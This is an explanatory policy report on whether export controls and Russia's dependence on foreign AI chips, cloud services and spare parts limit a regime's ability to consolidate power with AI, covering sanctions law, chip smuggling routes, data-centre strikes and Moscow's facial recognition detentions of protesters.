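# Sanctions and dependence on foreign chips, cloud services and spare parts as a limit on AI-enabled regimes

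## What a regime needs from abroad and how supply is cut off

Governments use sanctions and export controls to keep goods, services and money from states they regard as dangerous. Since 2022 computing hardware has been one of their main targets, especially in measures against Russia. They could also be used to slow a regime that has seized power and wants to rule with the help of artificial intelligence. Such a regime needs chips, servers, cameras, drones and perhaps robots, and most countries import nearly all of these.

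Rulers have always needed soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could replace many of these people, which would remove one of the older checks on a seizure of power. But the ruler would still depend on whoever makes the machines, and for most countries those makers are abroad. If foreign governments can stop the supply, they might slow the regime's consolidation, the process by which new rulers make their hold on power hard to reverse after seizing it.

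A regime can use AI to watch and police its population with far less hardware than it needs to keep up with the world's leading systems, which takes large numbers of the newest chips. Sanctions have hampered Russia and others in competing with the leading AI developers, but they may not hamper a secret police.

### Chips, rented computing and spare parts

Compute is the processing capacity available for training and running AI models. Most of it comes from accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, and the most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU). US regulators rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator from 2022, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak, which gives a TPP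 of roughly 15,800. Accelerators sit in servers with ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment, and a regime has to buy any of these it cannot make.

A regime can also rent computing power from a cloud provider, which runs the servers in its own data centres, often in another country, and charges for use. Renting is quick to start, but the customer owns nothing and the provider can close the account in a day.

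A regime still depends on foreign suppliers after it has bought the equipment. Disks, fans and power supplies fail, software needs updates, and complicated machines need technicians with the maker's training and parts. Urusov (2023), in *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard*, reports that US restrictions on the Russian electronics manufacturer Angstrem in 2016 made servicing much harder, years before the wider measures.

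How much compute a regime needs depends partly on whether it trains large AI models or only runs existing ones. Training creates a model in one large computation, while inference is each later use of that model, such as matching a face or summarising a phone call. A regime can avoid training a large model by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anybody can download and run without the maker's permission. It then needs hardware only for inference and perhaps some light adaptation, and the amount grows with the number of cameras, calls and messages it wants to process.

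The other important distinction is between stock, the hardware a regime already holds, and flow, the hardware it can still import or make each year. Export controls affect the flow. They don't remove servers already in data centres, although a lack of parts and updates will wear the stock down over time. Rented compute is the exception, since the customer has no stock to fall back on.

### Who makes the hardware

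Production of the most advanced chips is concentrated in a few firms. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the accelerators on the open market. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them, and Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories. The fast memory that accelerators need comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Chip factories need lithography machines, which project the circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced of these, and Nikon and Canon in Japan make others. China has firms at each of these stages, though most are some way behind. It dominates the market for cheaper goods such as surveillance cameras and small drones.

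A country can design its own processors and still depend on foreign suppliers. Russia had two firms, MCST and Baikal Electronics, whose processors could run servers. According to Urusov, TSMC made almost all of them, on a 28-nanometre process that was a decade old when Russia invaded Ukraine. Baikal's designs also used an architecture licensed from the British firm ARM. Moving a design to another factory is only slightly easier than developing a new chip, because each manufacturer has its own design rules, so even if another manufacturer had been willing to replace TSMC, the switch would have taken years.

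### The legal tools

An export control is a rule that bans the supply of listed goods, software or technology to a particular destination, user or use, or requires a licence for it. The American rules matter most because they reach so far outside the United States. *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions*, a client note from the law firm Akin Gump, lists three ordinary ways goods fall under them: they come from the United States, pass through it, or contain more than a minimal share of controlled American content.

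The foreign direct product rule adds a fourth, the one that makes a chip embargo possible. It extends the controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Suppose a firm designs a chip with American software and a Taiwanese factory makes it on American equipment. Even if the chip contains no American parts, a seller who knows it is going to the target country needs a US licence, and where Washington has a policy of denial, the seller will not normally get one. *Tech Sanctions Against Russia* (Epifanova, 2023) points out that hardly any high-end chips are made without US software or tools, so on paper the rule covers virtually all of them.

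Its weak point is that it depends on what the seller knows. A wholesaler who sells through a chain of resellers may not know where the chips end up, or may avoid finding out. US law counts wilful blindness as knowledge, but enforcers have to prove it.

US export rules also sort countries into groups, which are listed in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Country Group D:5 consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, among them Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. The bureau takes this list from the State Department's embargo notices, and the State Department's version prevails if the two differ. The licence requirements for advanced AI chips apply to D:5 countries, so a US arms embargo on a country ruled by a new junta would bring the chip controls with it.

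Washington would not have to claim new powers over foreign factories. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that the November 2026 revision of the chip rules keeps the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips in force for destinations worldwide. The revision also restricts renting compute to companies from D:5 countries.

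Governments can also restrict individual buyers by name. Companies on the US Entity List cannot receive controlled goods without a licence. The US Treasury's sanctions list goes further and bars Americans from doing business with the people and firms on it. The EU has its own lists. Its member governments decide on restrictions jointly, but national authorities carry them out, so enforcement can be uneven.

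Secondary sanctions are penalties on firms or banks in third countries that deal with a sanctioned party. They work largely through the dollar. National Law Review's *New Russia Sanctions Intensify Pressure on Banks Worldwide* (2023) describes the order that President Biden signed on 22 December 2023. A foreign bank involved in transactions that support Russia's military industry can lose its correspondent accounts, which it holds at American banks to make dollar payments. The Treasury may also block the bank's property, and for most banks a few Russian customers are not worth that risk.

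Finally, some firms leave voluntarily because they fear penalties or damage to their reputation, and their withdrawal can go well beyond what the law requires.

### The measures against Russia

Western states had restricted some exports to Russia since its annexation of Crimea in 2014. The United States greatly expanded its restrictions on 24 February 2022, the day of the full-scale invasion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) introduced a licence requirement for seven of the ten categories on the US control list, including electronics, computers, telecommunications, sensors and aerospace. It covered many civil aircraft parts that had not needed a licence before. The bureau's general policy was to refuse applications, but it reviewed those involving matters such as flight safety and humanitarian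 needs case by case.

The same rule contained two foreign direct product rules, one for Russia as a whole and a stricter one for its military buyers. Only the stricter one covered ordinary goods that are not on the control list. The bureau expected about 350 extra licence applications a year from the basic requirement and about 2,000 from the Russia-wide foreign direct product rule, which gives some idea of how much of the trade was in goods made outside the United States. It exempted the EU's members, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand from both foreign direct product rules because they had committed to similar controls.

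Belarus came under the licence requirement on 2 March. In April the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus Under the Export Administration Regulations* extended the requirement to every item on the control list for both countries.

TSMC stopped supplying its Russian partners almost immediately, Urusov writes, before Taiwan imposed official limits in June 2022. Those limits barred chips with a clock rate above 25 megahertz or more than 144 pins, which covered almost every modern processor. In March the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had threatened to essentially shut down SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, if it sent products to Russia. In May the United Kingdom sanctioned Baikal Electronics, which kept its existing ARM licences but could not get new ones for its next generation of chips.

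South Korea had 798 items on its list of banned exports by early 2023. The sanctioning states also agreed on a list of common high priority items, the goods they most want to keep from Russia's arms industry. The list now covers 50 categories, from integrated circuits to machine tools.

Foreign firms' withdrawal from Russia was less complete than their announcements suggested. Epifanova cites a count by Leave Russia, a project affiliated with the Kyiv School of Economics, in which only 10 of 192 foreign IT companies had left completely by May 2023. About 55% had ceased or suspended operations, and 22% continued as usual. Researchers at Yale, using a larger sample that included media and communication services, classed 91 of 267 companies as withdrawn. Microsoft halted new sales but kept servicing software it had already sold, and Intel reopened downloads of its drivers. For a regime that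 mainly needs its existing systems to keep running, this support may matter more than the lost sales.

The lists of buyers have kept growing. By mid-2023 the US Entity List included more than 450 organisations based in Russia. The EU diplomatic service's *EU adopts its largest-ever package of sanctions listings* covers almost 1,600 people and organisations in the Russian arms industry and its supply chains. On 25 November 2026 the Council of the EU's *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026) announced trade restrictions on 15 more Russian organisations. One organisation came off the list the same day after "credible assurances" that it would not trade sensitive goods with Russia, according to The Brussels Times' *Russia’s military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* (2026). So listing can change a supplier's behaviour. But governments are still adding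 names after almost five years, presumably because the trade keeps moving to other firms.

### Five conditions

The legal tools are clearly powerful on paper. For them to slow a regime's consolidation, however, five things must all hold.

1. Foreign governments actually sanction the new regime. They may not, if it controls something they need or if they prefer it to the alternative. The section on Myanmar's junta tests this.
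2. The sanctions reduce what reaches the regime. They can do so by stopping shipments or by raising their cost. A price premium is how much more a sanctioned buyer pays than others for the same kind of good, so a premium of 100% means double the price and, on a fixed budget, half the hardware. The evidence is in the sections on Russia's AI data centres, on imported parts in its drones, robots and machine tools, and on cut-offs of foreign cloud services.
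3. Consolidation needs more than the regime already holds. Russia's facial recognition cameras and the surveillance systems of Iran and North Korea bear on this, as do the estimates of how much computing power consolidation takes.
4. No outside supplier fills the gap. An outside supplier is a state willing to sell a sanctioned regime what others withhold. In most of these cases that state is China, which has a section to itself.
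5. The shortage comes before consolidation is complete. A cut-off that takes hold in year eight is of little use if the opposition was in prison by year two. The section on aircraft without authorised spare parts shows how long operators can stretch complicated machines, and the section on computing power asks the same about a stock of chips.

Because all five conditions must hold, showing that sanctions hurt is not enough, and the chance of success can be low even when no single condition looks unlikely. As an illustration, if each condition had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 17%. In practice they are not independent. A regime with a powerful friend, for example, may be both harder to sanction and easier to supply.

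### Which regimes the question concerns

The question concerns regimes in countries outside the leading chip supply chain, which are most of the world's countries. China is a partial exception because it makes many of its own chips and supplies other sanctioned states. A takeover in the United States would be different because the new rulers would control the main accelerator designers, the largest cloud companies, most of the legal tools described above and an enormous stock of hardware already in the country. They would still need factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and machines from the Netherlands and Japan, so foreign governments would have some leverage over new supply. But those governments would be acting against the United States, without the American rules that have sustained the embargo on Russia.

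## Russia's AI data centres after 2022

Russia is the best test so far of whether export controls reduce the supply of advanced hardware to a government determined to buy it. It had money and good programmers but made almost none of this hardware itself. Nearly five years into the controls, its companies still get thousands of accelerators, though far fewer than they could have bought on an open market.

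### Processors without a factory

The Russian state wanted processors that foreigners could not cut off, and it counted on MCST's Elbrus and Baikal Electronics' Baikal chips, although both depended on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. These were general-purpose chips, so they could have replaced the ordinary processors in an AI server but not Nvidia's accelerators.

When TSMC stopped deliveries in early 2022, more than 300,000 finished or part-finished Baikal chips stayed in Taiwan, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. Baikal Electronics froze its server processor, which TSMC was going to make on a 16-nanometre process, and it never went into mass production. In December 2022 Maksut Shadaev, the minister of digital development, acknowledged that the designs were Russian but no factory in Russia could make the chips.

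Moving the designs to another factory would have meant redoing most of the work. Engineers can reuse a processor's logic at any factory, but its physical layout of transistors and wires uses standard cells, memory blocks and interface circuits that one factory has tested on its own process. Changing factories therefore requires a new layout, new masks, new test chips and another round of corrections.

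The Russian government explored a move to the Chinese chip manufacturers SMIC and Hua Hong. According to The Russia Program, both were unwilling because they feared US secondary sanctions. A large chip factory has much more to lose from American penalties than the small trading firms that now carry accelerators to Russia.

Russian plants can make microcontrollers and some specialised chips for the military and industry, but Urusov judged in 2023 that they could not make modern server processors. The plants also depend on foreign machines and materials. Rostec, the state defence conglomerate, was then still preparing to produce 150- and 200-millimetre silicon wafers, while the world's advanced factories use 300-millimetre wafers.

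The most advanced chipmaking process in Russian factories is about 65 nanometres, and they use it only in small volumes. Leading manufacturers reached that stage around 2006. The government's roadmap aims for 28 nanometres by 2030. Sokolov points out in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* that this is 2011 technology. These numbers are now more like brand names than measurements, but a smaller number still means more transistors in the same area of silicon. Nvidia's largest 28-nanometre graphics chip, from 2015, had 8 billion transistors, while the H100, from 2022, has 80 billion. So even if Russia meets its target on time, the biggest accelerator it could make in 2030 would have roughly a tenth as many transistors as the H100.

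That would be hopeless for training a leading model, but less so for inference. Google's first AI chip, which it put into its data centres in 2015, was a 28-nanometre part that only ran trained models. It performed up to 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 740, roughly a twentieth of the H100's. A ministry that wanted to match faces or transcribe phone calls could manage with chips like that if it had enough of them and enough electricity, but for now it has to import its chips.

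### The fall in imports

A Wall Street Journal analysis of United Nations trade data, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, gives one measure of the controls' effect. It found that Russia's imports of GPUs and other chips essential for AI were 84% lower in 2024 (the article, from around December 2025, says "last year") than before the war. Over roughly the same period, the share coming from China and Hong Kong rose from 22% to 92%.

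China and Hong Kong's 92% share of Russia's chip imports in 2024 doesn't show that China filled the gap, though people often read it that way. Suppose Russia imported 100 units before the war, 22 of them from China and Hong Kong. In 2024 it imported 16, of which they supplied a little under 15. On these figures, China and Hong Kong shipped about a third less than before, and their share rose because everyone else's deliveries fell from 78 units to about one. This calculation takes 2021 as the base year for both figures, which the article doesn't quite spell out. The chips were also not necessarily Chinese, since many were presumably Western designs that passed through Chinese or Hong Kong traders.

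An 84% drop also understates how far Russia fell behind. Nvidia's sales to data centres grew more than tenfold between 2021 and 2024, so Russia's purchases shrank to a sixth of their old volume while the rest of the world was buying many times more than before. If the 84% refers to value, higher prices for sanctioned buyers would mean that the number of chips fell even further.

However, the data surely miss some trade. Russia stopped publishing detailed import statistics in 2022, so the UN figures rest largely on what other countries report selling to it, and smugglers have good reason to misreport. TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026) cites Russian customs figures in which imports of Intel processors fell 95% in 2024. Yet one Russian computer maker, Rikor, reported buying more than 120,000 processors that year, about 30% more than the year before,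 so the official count was missing many of the processors that arrived. An 84% fall in recorded imports of AI chips is still good evidence of a large drop, but the true drop could be a good deal smaller.

### What still arrives

In December 2026 the Finnish public broadcaster Yle reported that Russian customs records since the start of the full-scale war showed more than €100 million worth of Nvidia products, most of them on US or EU sanctions lists (summarised in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*, 2026). More than 300 companies sold the products to Russia from China, the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia and elsewhere, and Nvidia sold none directly. A few shipments passed through the EU, and the head of one Finnish intermediary faces charges of violating sanctions.

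Most of the 300 sellers appear in the records only once. This makes them hard to stop, because a company may have left the trade by the time a government lists it. According to TechSpot, nearly 80 of the sellers are now on US or EU lists. The trade is also small, averaging about €330,000 per seller, roughly the price of one good AI server. Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive, told the Wall Street Journal that "the crucial problem is buying them at scale."

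Yle's total for nearly five years of recorded Nvidia imports, which TechSpot converts to $108 million, would buy 3,600 H100s at the 2024 price of about $30,000 each, or 1,800 if Russian buyers paid twice that. These are upper limits on the number of data-centre accelerators in the recorded imports, because the total also includes cheaper products such as the small Jetson modules found in Russian drones. The recorded imports would therefore have filled at most 4% of xAI's Colossus data centre, which opened in Memphis in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s. Larger data centres have opened since.

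However, Yle's total can't cover the whole trade. TechSpot also reports that an Indian pharmaceutical company shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia within five months in 2024. They were worth around $300 million, almost three times everything Yle counted, and 998 of them contained H100s. The exports were legal under Indian trade rules. Yle probably missed them because the seller declared them as Dell servers rather than Nvidia products, and there may well be other shipments like this.

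The servers cost about $270,000 each, close to the normal price of a machine with eight H100s. If all 998 were of that type, they held about 8,000 accelerators. The price suggests that the premium on the export invoice was small, though the final buyers in Russia may have paid more.

Moscow State University's MSU-270 supercomputer shows how a well-connected buyer gets such equipment. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Builds Nvidia-Powered MSU-270 Supercomputer Restricted to Elite Circle* (2026) summarises an April 2026 investigation of the machine by the independent Russian outlet T-invariant. The machine cost at least $37.4 million. Its Nvidia components came through a Chinese intermediary, although Nvidia had stopped doing business in Russia in 2022. The procurement documents listed the components under an invented brand name. If sellers also use invented names on customs forms, searching the forms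 for Nvidia's name will not find the goods.

Katerina Tikhonova, whom the press widely describes as a daughter of President Vladimir Putin, reportedly oversees MSU-270. Most of the university's own computing specialists can't use it and rely on an older machine, Lomonosov-2, which often breaks down. This account comes from UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet with a motive to make Russia look bad, but the rationing it describes is what one would expect, since people near the top get scarce accelerators first. A regime could presumably give its security services the same priority, at the expense of universities and private companies.

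Reuters reported in November 2026 that Russia built the supercomputers it uses for AI training before the war, which seems to conflict with Moscow State University's unveiling of the MSU-270 in 2023. Reuters most likely meant the big corporate systems, such as Sberbank's Christofari Neo and Yandex's Chervonenkis, both from 2021. If so, the statement is true of Russia's best-known machines, with the MSU-270 as an exception.

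Russian manufacturers also advertise servers for chips they can't legally import. In December 2025 Delta Computers presented the Delta Sprut XL. According to its data sheet, the server takes Intel Xeon 6 processors and up to 20 Nvidia H200s, the H100's successor with more memory. Sokolov reports that the company's founder, Andrey Chernyshev, had admitted earlier that year that "for now, we are on foreign chips". The company's own contribution is a board that fits more accelerators than a standard Western server. The data sheet doesn't show how many of these machines have been bought, or whether the buyers could fill the slots. But the company probably wouldn't have designed a product around the H200 if it expected none to be available.

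The table compares the documented quantities. All the accelerator counts for Russia are rough, and the one for MSU-270 assumes the money bought H100 servers at the price of the Indian shipment.

| | Value | Approximate number of accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia products in Yle's records, 2022–2026 | $108 million | at most 1,800 to 3,600 |
| Dell servers from India, 2024 | $300 million | 8,000 |
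| MSU-270 | at least $37.4 million | 1,100 |
| Colossus in Memphis at its opening, 2024 | | 100,000 |

Eight thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed for three months would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly what outsiders usually estimate it took to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The Russia Program argues that Russian companies can adapt existing models on small clusters but can't train large ones from scratch. On these numbers, getting the chips into one place is a bigger problem than their total quantity. Training a model of that size requires thousands of accelerators in the same building with fast links between them, and Russia's arrive in small lots for many different owners.

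The supply is also erratic. RBC-Ukraine describes an investigation by the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus into a network that had been sending H100s and H200s to Russia through China. When the story broke, the Chinese intermediaries were running out of stock. They urgently tried to order more from an American company, which refused because it feared prosecution. A buyer who needs a steady supply over several years can't rely on such dealers.

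### The drone strikes of October 2026

On 8, 9 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) reports that operations stopped at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, and that part of the infrastructure in the Kaluga region failed. The third site, near Vladimir, went offline. Drones also hit facilities of Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that leads Russia's work on AI. The sites damaged that month held roughly 11% of the country's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). That would be nearly 290 megawatts, based on The Russia Program's figure of 2.6 gigawatts for all Russian data centres in April 2024.

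Yandex had prepared to lose only one of its six data centres. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* (2026) explains that the company regularly practised shutting one down and moving its load to the other five. Two complete shutdowns and a partial one used up the spare capacity. Taxis, payments, email and food delivery failed, as did the websites of many companies that rented Yandex's servers. Yandex advised its cloud customers to arrange backup capacity with competitors.

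A month later most services were working again. Yandex had restored access to about 97% of the affected customer data and permanently lost the rest. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that full repairs could take up to six months.

Sanctions may not explain the six months, because data centres can be slow to repair even without them. Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in the spring of 2026. Amazon can buy any hardware it wants, but by mid-September it still hadn't finished recovering data in parts of the United Arab Emirates and had permanently lost data in Bahrain.

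Scarcity matters most for the accelerators. If a strike destroyed 1,000 of them, Russia would need well over a year to replace them at the rate implied by Yle's records, which is at most about 60 a month. At the rate of the Indian shipments in 2024, it would need less than three weeks. Russian companies keep the details of their data centres confidential, so outsiders don't know how many accelerators the drones destroyed, or which of these rates is closer to the current one. But an owner who can't count on replacements has to treat its machines as a fixed stock, and spread them out or hide them.

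Few governments would bomb a new dictatorship's data centres, but a fire, a flood or sabotage by opponents at home could do similar damage to a regime that had put its surveillance into a few large buildings. Even so, Russia lost the use of only about a tenth of its capacity and had most services back within weeks.

### The position in late 2026

Russia's leaders now talk fairly openly about the shortage. At Sberbank's annual AI conference in Moscow on 26 November 2026, Putin named electricity, power grids and complex components as "bottlenecks in the technological race" and called for massive new investment to overcome them, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne as *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026).

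China is the obvious place for Russia to look for chips. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, went there in May 2026 to discuss access to the most advanced Chinese accelerators. A person with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive. China has too few advanced chips for its own companies, and that shortage alone may be enough to delay sales to Sberbank.

Less advanced Chinese chips do seem to be available. VTB, another large state bank, which finances the project around MSU-270, began using Chinese GPUs in March 2026 for computer vision, speech recognition and generative AI. Its deputy president, Vadim Kulik, said that in tests they performed well "without significant modifications", according to UNITED24 Media. Kulik is not a neutral judge, since his bank had just bought the chips. Still, surveillance systems mostly recognise images and speech, so policing may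 not need the most advanced chips that Sberbank wanted.

Russia's own rules cause some of the shortage in state systems. In October 2026 a working group under a government subcommission proposed allowing foreign GPUs in the approved equipment that runs state information systems and critical infrastructure, because Russia has no suitable GPUs of its own, according to the headline of CNews' *Иностранные графические процессоры допустят к работе на критической инфраструктуре и госсистемах России* (2026). The working group also warned that foreign hardware may not work properly with Russian software. The digital ministry responded that all the relevant agencies would have to agree and that security requirements still applied. The state has therefore been keeping the same chips that Russian companies smuggle in out of its most sensitive systems, though it could lift this restriction quickly if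 it needed to.

The other option is to use data centres in Kazakhstan. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told Putin at the November conference that Sberbank and Yandex were welcome in the Kazakh market. A new Russian decree, which Putin signed after the drone attacks, lets companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree. Neither Sberbank nor Yandex has said publicly whether it will do so.

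Kazakhstan can buy Nvidia's newest chips legally. In October, Freedom Holding, a large Kazakh financial group, announced an order for up to 300 servers with B300 chips, which are more than twice as fast as the H100. At eight chips per server, that would be up to 2,400 chips, probably with more computing power than all the Nvidia products in Yle's records. There is no sign that Freedom means to rent them to Russians. Its founder, Timur Turlov, gave up Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut business ties with Russia.

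Tokayev's offer also depends on Kazakhstan's ability to keep balancing between the United States and China. It is the only country to have joined both an American-led AI initiative and a rival Chinese one, and Washington is signalling that Kazakhstan may have to choose, according to RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*. Rented servers in Kazakhstan would be safer from Ukrainian drones than servers near Moscow, but more exposed to American pressure.

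### Sanctions and the other causes

Russia is behind in AI. On the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users rate models, the best Russian model ranked 25th in late 2025, below old versions of ChatGPT. Experts at the state-run Higher School of Economics in Moscow put Russia three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI. It is harder to say how much of this lag comes from the chip controls, because several other things went wrong at the same time.

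Emigration was probably the most serious of these problems. Russian officials have said that at least 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022 and did not come back. Anna Fedosova, who worked in the Russian technology sector and now runs a company in Prague, estimated for the Wall Street Journal that 70% to 80% of the most talented AI workers had gone. Her figure is a guess, and as an emigrant she may overrate those who left, but employers in Moscow also complain that they can't hire top engineers. Most of these people left because of the war and the fear of conscription, so a regime that seized power violently might lose many of its specialists even without sanctions.

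Russian AI companies are also short of capital. They raised about $30 million in venture funding in 2024, while OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion. Financial sanctions explain part of this, because they cut companies off from foreign investors. The central bank also made domestic borrowing very expensive by keeping its key rate at 21% from October 2024 to June 2025, mostly in response to inflation from war spending.

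Electricity is also a constraint. Finding a site for a 60-megawatt data centre in Moscow or St Petersburg can take up to three years, according to The Russia Program, and the price of rack space in Moscow rose 35% in 2024. Russia's data centres use only about 1% of the country's generating capacity, so the problem seems to be grid connections where companies want to build, and more chips would not solve it.

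Aleksei Kiselev, an economist writing for Carnegie Politika, thinks Russia's problems with AI began long before the war, mainly because of weak institutions: courts don't protect property, and elites can take over any business that succeeds (bne IntelliNews, *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race*, 2026). Russia's spending on research and development has barely changed as a share of GDP since 2010, and its most successful founders now build their companies abroad. Nebius, which Yandex's co-founder Arkady Volozh set up in the Netherlands, won a contract worth billions of dollars to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Kiselev argues that a company based in Russia could not have won that contract even without sanctions, because no global corporation would give Russian agencies access to its customers' data.

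This is persuasive about start-ups and investors but explains much less about Sberbank, which has state backing and made a profit of about $17 billion in 2024. Ten thousand H100s in servers would have cost about $340 million at normal prices, or 2% of that profit. Yandex was also a serious developer when it could buy the hardware it wanted. In June 2022 it released YaLM 100B, then one of the largest open-weight language models in the world, after training it for 65 days on 800 Nvidia accelerators from before the war. For these two companies, the chip controls look like the main limit on training larger models, though electricity and staff are almost as important. For the rest of the Russian industry, the other causes may well matter more.

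### Running models instead of training them

Russian companies have adapted by training less. T-Bank, a large online bank, built its language models by taking Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and training them further on Russian text. It says this saves up to 90% of the cost of training a model from scratch. Some of the best-known models from Yandex and Sberbank are reportedly also built on Chinese models. Chip controls don't cover open-weight models, and a company that has downloaded one can keep running it whatever the US or Chinese government later decides.

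Use of AI in Russia is growing very fast. Companies' use of GPU time from Russian cloud providers rose 507% year on year in the first half of 2026, according to bne IntelliNews. In 2023, Urusov predicted that the computing power available to Russian companies and agencies would keep shrinking. That now looks too pessimistic, at least for GPUs, although such a large percentage rise is easier from a small base.

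The most common GPU among the companies surveyed was Nvidia's A4000, a workstation card from 2021 with 16 gigabytes of memory. It is unsuited to training leading models, but it can run a small language model or analyse video from a set of cameras. Russian firms use AI mainly for such tasks as customer support, fraud prevention and computer vision.

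## Russia's facial recognition cameras under sanctions

Russian organisations can still analyse video on modest GPUs, and the police are keen to do so. Moscow began building its camera network in the 2010s and introduced face recognition across the city during the 2018 World Cup. Most other regions had little face recognition when the export controls arrived in 2022. If a shortage of chips holds back domestic control, the effect should be visible here.

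### How the system works

A face recognition network turns video into police alerts in six steps.

1. A camera films a street, a doorway or a ticket gate and sends compressed video to a server.
2. The server decompresses the video and selects some of the frames.
3. A neural network finds the faces in each frame.
4. A second network converts each face into a template, a list of several hundred numbers. Its developers have trained it so that two photos of the same person give similar lists and photos of different people do not.
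5. The software compares the template with those of everybody on a watch list and scores the similarity.
6. If a score passes a threshold, nearby police officers get an alert.

A low match threshold helps police catch more wanted people but also leads them to stop more people who aren't wanted. If one passenger in 10,000 set off a false alarm, a metro with a million passengers a day would send the police 100 false alerts daily.

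Accelerators help most with decompressing video, finding faces and making templates, because this work is continuous and grows with the number of cameras. Ordinary processors can do it, but more slowly. Intel describes a video system from the software company AxxonSoft that detects people and vehicles on Core Ultra processors, which are PC chips with some AI acceleration. That system doesn't recognise faces, which takes additional processing.

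Searching the watch list takes little computing power. If each template has 512 numbers of two bytes each, a list of a million people takes up about one gigabyte. An ordinary server that reads 100 gigabytes a second from memory can search it in a hundredth of a second. Searching a whole population takes more. In 2021 NtechLab, a Russian supplier, advertised a search of 1.5 billion photos in under 0.3 seconds. The same server would need about 15 seconds for that, so the company must use many machines, faster memory or an index that skips most of the templates.

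Russian suppliers had trained good recognition networks before 2022 and could keep installing them in new cities without training them again.

A city with too few accelerators can also analyse fewer frames per second, or limit live recognition to places everyone has to pass, such as metro gates. It can store the rest of the video and search it only after something has happened.

### Detaining people before they protest

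The most detailed account of how the police use the system is Masri's *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent*, which Reuters published in March 2023. Masri reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in Moscow metro stations. The court records showed that cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Most were arrested in 2021 after joining anti-government demonstrations. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the police also began stopping people before they could protest.

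Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee, stood alone in Pushkin Square in May 2022 with a home-made anti-war poster. A little over a week later, officers stopped him in the metro on his way to a protest and told him the face recognition system had flagged him. They detained him again the same evening, and then in June, August and September. None of the 29 people were charged after these stops, which lasted between ten minutes and 18 hours. At least 12 signed a promise not to protest or a statement that police had warned them.

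OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors repression, counted at least 141 preventive detentions in 2022. Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022* lists 37 of them on Victory Day in May, 43 on Russia Day in June and 41 on Flag Day in August. So about 86% of the counted detentions took place on three public holidays, when the authorities expected protests. The police evidently had a list of likely protesters and used it on those days.

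The 29 interviewees are not a random sample, and 28 of them knew about the cameras mainly from what officers had told them. Officers could have traced some of them by phone, or exaggerated what the cameras can do. But the police usually came within seconds or minutes of the person passing the gate, and one officer had a handheld device with about ten photos of the man he was stopping, apparently all from metro cameras on different dates, which is hard to explain without face recognition.

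A server can search recordings for protesters overnight, but stopping a passenger at the gate requires a result within seconds. The police moved to this more demanding use in the same months that Nvidia and Intel stopped selling to Russia, presumably using hardware the city already had.

A small number of detentions was enough to have an effect. Several of the people Masri interviewed left the country. One of them, the activist Alexander Zharov, told Reuters in *Facial recognition helping Putin curb dissent with the aid of U.S. tech* (2023) that "the state has gained a new instrument of repression".

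Police continued to use face recognition to make arrests. *Kremlin Leaks* (Carlson, Laine and colleagues, 2024) reports that OVD-Info found 19 cases in which police used it to arrest people who had attended the funeral of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in March 2024.

### The suppliers and their chips

Contracts posted on the state tender website in 2022 list four recognition products in Moscow's system. Three are Russian: FindFace from NtechLab, Luna Platform from VisionLabs and FaceSDK from Tevian. Rostec has owned part of NtechLab since 2018, the mobile operator MTS owns VisionLabs, and staff of Moscow State University founded Tevian. The fourth product, Kipod, comes from Synesis in Belarus.

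At least three of these companies had used American chips. According to Nvidia's website, NtechLab and VisionLabs used its GPUs, which speed up the matching of images. An Intel document described how Synesis used Intel processors to improve Kipod "for law enforcement". A VisionLabs executive told Reuters that Nvidia's GPUs were the "industry standard" for training such systems.

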